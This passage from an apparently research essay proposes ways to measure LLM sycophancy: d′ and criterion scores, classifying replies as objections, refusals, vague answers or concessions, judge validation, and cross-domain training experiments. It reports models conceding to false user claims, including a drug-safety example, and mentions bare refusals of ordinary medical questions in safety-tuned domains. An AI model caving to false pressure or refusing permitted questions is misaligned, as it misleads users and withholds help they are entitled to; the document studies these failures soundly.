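The function z turns a percentage into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve. So z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two acceptance rates on this scale. It is 0 if the model accepts true and false claims equally often, and it rises as the model separates them better. In the example, the model is firmer in medicine but distinguishes true claims from false ones less well there.

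A second number captures the firmness. Dong and colleagues call it the criterion:

c = −½[z(valid accepted) + z(false accepted)]

Measured reluctance to change an answer is strong for medicine, at 1.24, and close to neutral for history, at −0.08. Accuracy alone would not have shown the difference between two models that Dong and colleagues studied. The models were almost equally accurate at deciding when to call a tool, at 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called it and the other called it most of the time.

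Real results can show the same pattern as the invented ones. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, GPT-4o was much firmer on safety than on knowledge, but its acceptance rates give a d′ of only 0.52 on safety, compared with 1.02 on knowledge. This is only an illustration, because there were few wrong safety answers and the two domains differed in difficulty.

Training a model to resist pressure can make the problem worse. Ma, Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers on a fact-checking dataset (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026). The trained model gave in to false pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when shown evidence. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted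 only 27% to 47% of the right answers that users tentatively offered.

Short replies can also make a model look worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged right and wrong answers with the same message, which named no alternative. When Qwen3-4B's replies were limited to 96 tokens, it dropped 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.2. With 1,024 tokens, it caved more often, dropping 13.6% of its right answers, but it also used the space to find its mistakes and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Its d′ rose to about 0.9.

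Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. By that standard, a model need not accept an unexplained correction even when the user is right, which is an objection to counting valid corrections at all. The test should therefore include a second round in which the user supports the valid correction with real evidence and the false claim with an equally detailed but unsound argument. The first round, in which the user gives no reasons, tests whether the model draws on its own knowledge, and the second tests whether it can weigh evidence.

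### Scoring the replies

A score of "changed" or "unchanged" is too crude. Suppose the user insists that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The replies fall into four kinds:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct objection | "No, taking them together raises your risk of serious bleeding." |
| Bare refusal | "I can't give advice about medicines." |
| Vague answer | "Everyone responds differently, so see how you feel." |
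| Concession | "You're right, that should be fine." |

Refusals and vague answers don't defend the fact. Counting refusals as firm would make models look firmer in safety-tuned domains, where they refuse more often. Vague answers made up a fifth of the replies in the MedPRESS conversations about unsafe health beliefs, which is enough to change a result. Researchers could calculate d′ twice, first counting vague answers as firm and then as concessions, and see whether the ranking of domains changes.

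Many replies mix these kinds. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labels phrases instead of whole replies and found that models buried their objections in agreeable wording in five languages, from English to Yoruba. In an experiment with 300 people, the structure and phrasing of an objection were related to how well it corrected their beliefs. A judge that looks only at a reply's opening words can overstate caving. Lee found that OLMo 2 7B opened about 80% of its replies to one set of questions with a concession or apology but abandoned only 20% of its right answers.

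A test should grade the model's reason separately from its conclusion. A model that rejects the claim about ibuprofen because "you should always follow your doctor's advice" has reached the right conclusion without showing that it knows about the bleeding risk.

Most studies use a language model to score the answers, and it may judge one subject better than another. If it missed a quarter of the concessions in medicine and none in history, a true concession rate of 20% in both subjects would be measured as 15% in medicine and 20% in history. Two scoring methods can disagree badly on a new subject, as they did in the experiment with invented drugs, where the kappa was 0.078.

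Human checks of automated judges are often small. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4%. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, the sycophancy judge agreed with people on whether a reply was acceptable in 39 of 50 cases. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. Gupta and colleagues had four people label only 48 replies, but they also measured how well the people agreed with one another. The judge agreed with the majority label with a kappa of 0.70, compared with an average of 0.63 between pairs of people. Comparing domains requires a check like this in every domain, with a few hundred replies in each.

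### Modelling the results

Once they have the scores, researchers can estimate the effects together in a single regression:

z(P) = b₀ + b₁·valid + b₂·tuned + b₃·(valid × tuned) + b₄·margin + b₅·cost + item + model

P is the probability that the model accepts the user's claim. "Valid" is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and "tuned" is 1 in a safety-tuned domain and 0 elsewhere. A full analysis would also let the effects of margin and cost differ between true and false claims.

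In the invented example, if we leave out the other terms, b₀ is −0.52, which is z for false pushback in history, and b₁ is 1.20, which is d′ in history. The value of b₂ is −1.12 because the model accepts false pushback much less often in medicine than in history, and b₃ is −0.40 because its d′ is 0.40 lower in medicine.

If models follow topic rules, b₂ should stay well below zero even after the regression accounts for margin and cost, and b₃ may be negative too. If knowledge and checking explain everything, both coefficients should shrink to about zero. If models have a general disposition toward honesty, both should also be near zero, and a model that separates true from false claims better than other models in one domain should also do so in the other domains when the questions are matched.

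The terms "item" and "model" are random effects. They treat the questions and models as samples from larger populations, so that one unusual question or model isn't mistaken for a general result. Ye and colleagues analysed their experts and behaviours this way. Without these terms, 10,000 conversations with five models would seem to be much stronger evidence than they are. De Marez and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their ranking of pressure types, whose margins of error cover new questions and new false answers but not new models. Domains are also a sample, and with only four of each kind, the estimate of b₂ will be rough.

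Each question also needs many runs. Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 replies per question, because a model that caves in a fifth of its replies may not cave in its most likely one.

### Training on one domain and testing on the rest

The first part of the test can show that models are firmer in tuned domains, but not that the tuning caused it. For that, researchers would start with one model and train several copies of it:

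- one on refusals of dangerous medical requests, which is what most safety data contain
- one on medical facts, with no disputes
- one on medical disputes in which the user is right half the time
- one on the same disputes with the replies shuffled, as a placebo

The first copy would test the safety-tuning explanation most directly. If it became no firmer on medical facts than the placebo, ordinary safety training could hardly be the reason that models defend them. The second would show how much firmness comes from knowledge alone. For the third, the question is how far the effect spreads, which a transfer ratio can express:

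transfer ratio = improvement in the held-out domain / improvement in the trained domain

Suppose that training on medical disputes cuts the rate of flips from 40% to 10% in medicine and from 40% to 28% in history. The rate falls 12 points in history and 30 in medicine, a ratio of 0.4. A ratio near 0 would suggest that the model learned something specific to medicine, as we would expect if it follows topic rules. A ratio near 1 would suggest that it learned something general, which might be honesty, a habit of checking claims, or stubbornness.

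Measuring d′ before and after training helps to rule out stubbornness. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, the Llama model trained only to resist became far firmer on knowledge questions, but its d′ on them rose only from 0.39 to 0.44. If such a model had been trained only on medicine and had become just as stubborn about history, its transfer ratio would have been close to 1.

Floors and ceilings distort the ratio. If the model had flipped on only 6% of history questions before training, it could have improved by at most 6 points, and the ratio could not have exceeded 0.2. The ratio can also be too high. If training cuts flips from 10% to 0% in medicine and from 40% to 20% in history, the ratio is 2, although the training removed every flip in medicine and only half of those in history.

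The best remedy is to choose questions on which the model flips about equally often in both domains before training. Researchers can also measure the improvements in z, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the ratio in the first example is 0.32 instead of 0.4. The ratio becomes unstable if the trained domain hardly improves, because its denominator is then close to zero.

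Repeating the experiment in reverse, with training on history and testing on medicine, would show whether medicine is special. If the model relies on separate rules for each topic, firmness should spread little in either direction. If firmness spread from medicine to history but not back, existing rules about medicine might be interfering, though the same result could occur if the model were already near maximum firmness on medicine.

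### Which steps researchers have taken

The table lists the studies that come closest to each step.

| Step | Closest studies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tuned and untuned domains | *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*; Pulipaka and colleagues | Confirmation of which domains developers tuned |
| Match on truth margin | De Marez and colleagues, between models | Medical questions matched with others |
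| Match on verification cost | *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, within logic puzzles | Matching across subjects |
| Use the same words for true and false claims | Gupta and colleagues; Lee | A comparison of tuned and untuned domains |
| Separate belief from accuracy | Ren and colleagues | Users who offer valid corrections |
| Separate the four kinds of reply and grade the reason | Parts of it in several studies | All of it in one study |
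| Validate the judge in every domain | Small overall checks | Separate figures for each subject |
| Treat items and models as random effects | *Why LLMs Give In* | More than five models, and subjects besides medicine |
| Train on one domain and test on others | The "model immunization" study | Valid corrections and equal starting rates |

Transfer is the least developed step. For model immunization, a rough estimate puts the transfer ratio at about 0.5. *Pressure, What Pressure?* trained models to resist claims of authority and found that they gave in to other kinds of pressure 1 to 4 points less often. This shows transfer between kinds of pressure rather than between subjects.

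Most of the missing work doesn't require a commercial laboratory. Researchers have already fine-tuned open models with about 8 billion parameters on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and the four medical copies would need little more than that. But the result might not hold for the largest commercial models, which have had far more safety training, and only their developers could run the same experiment on them.
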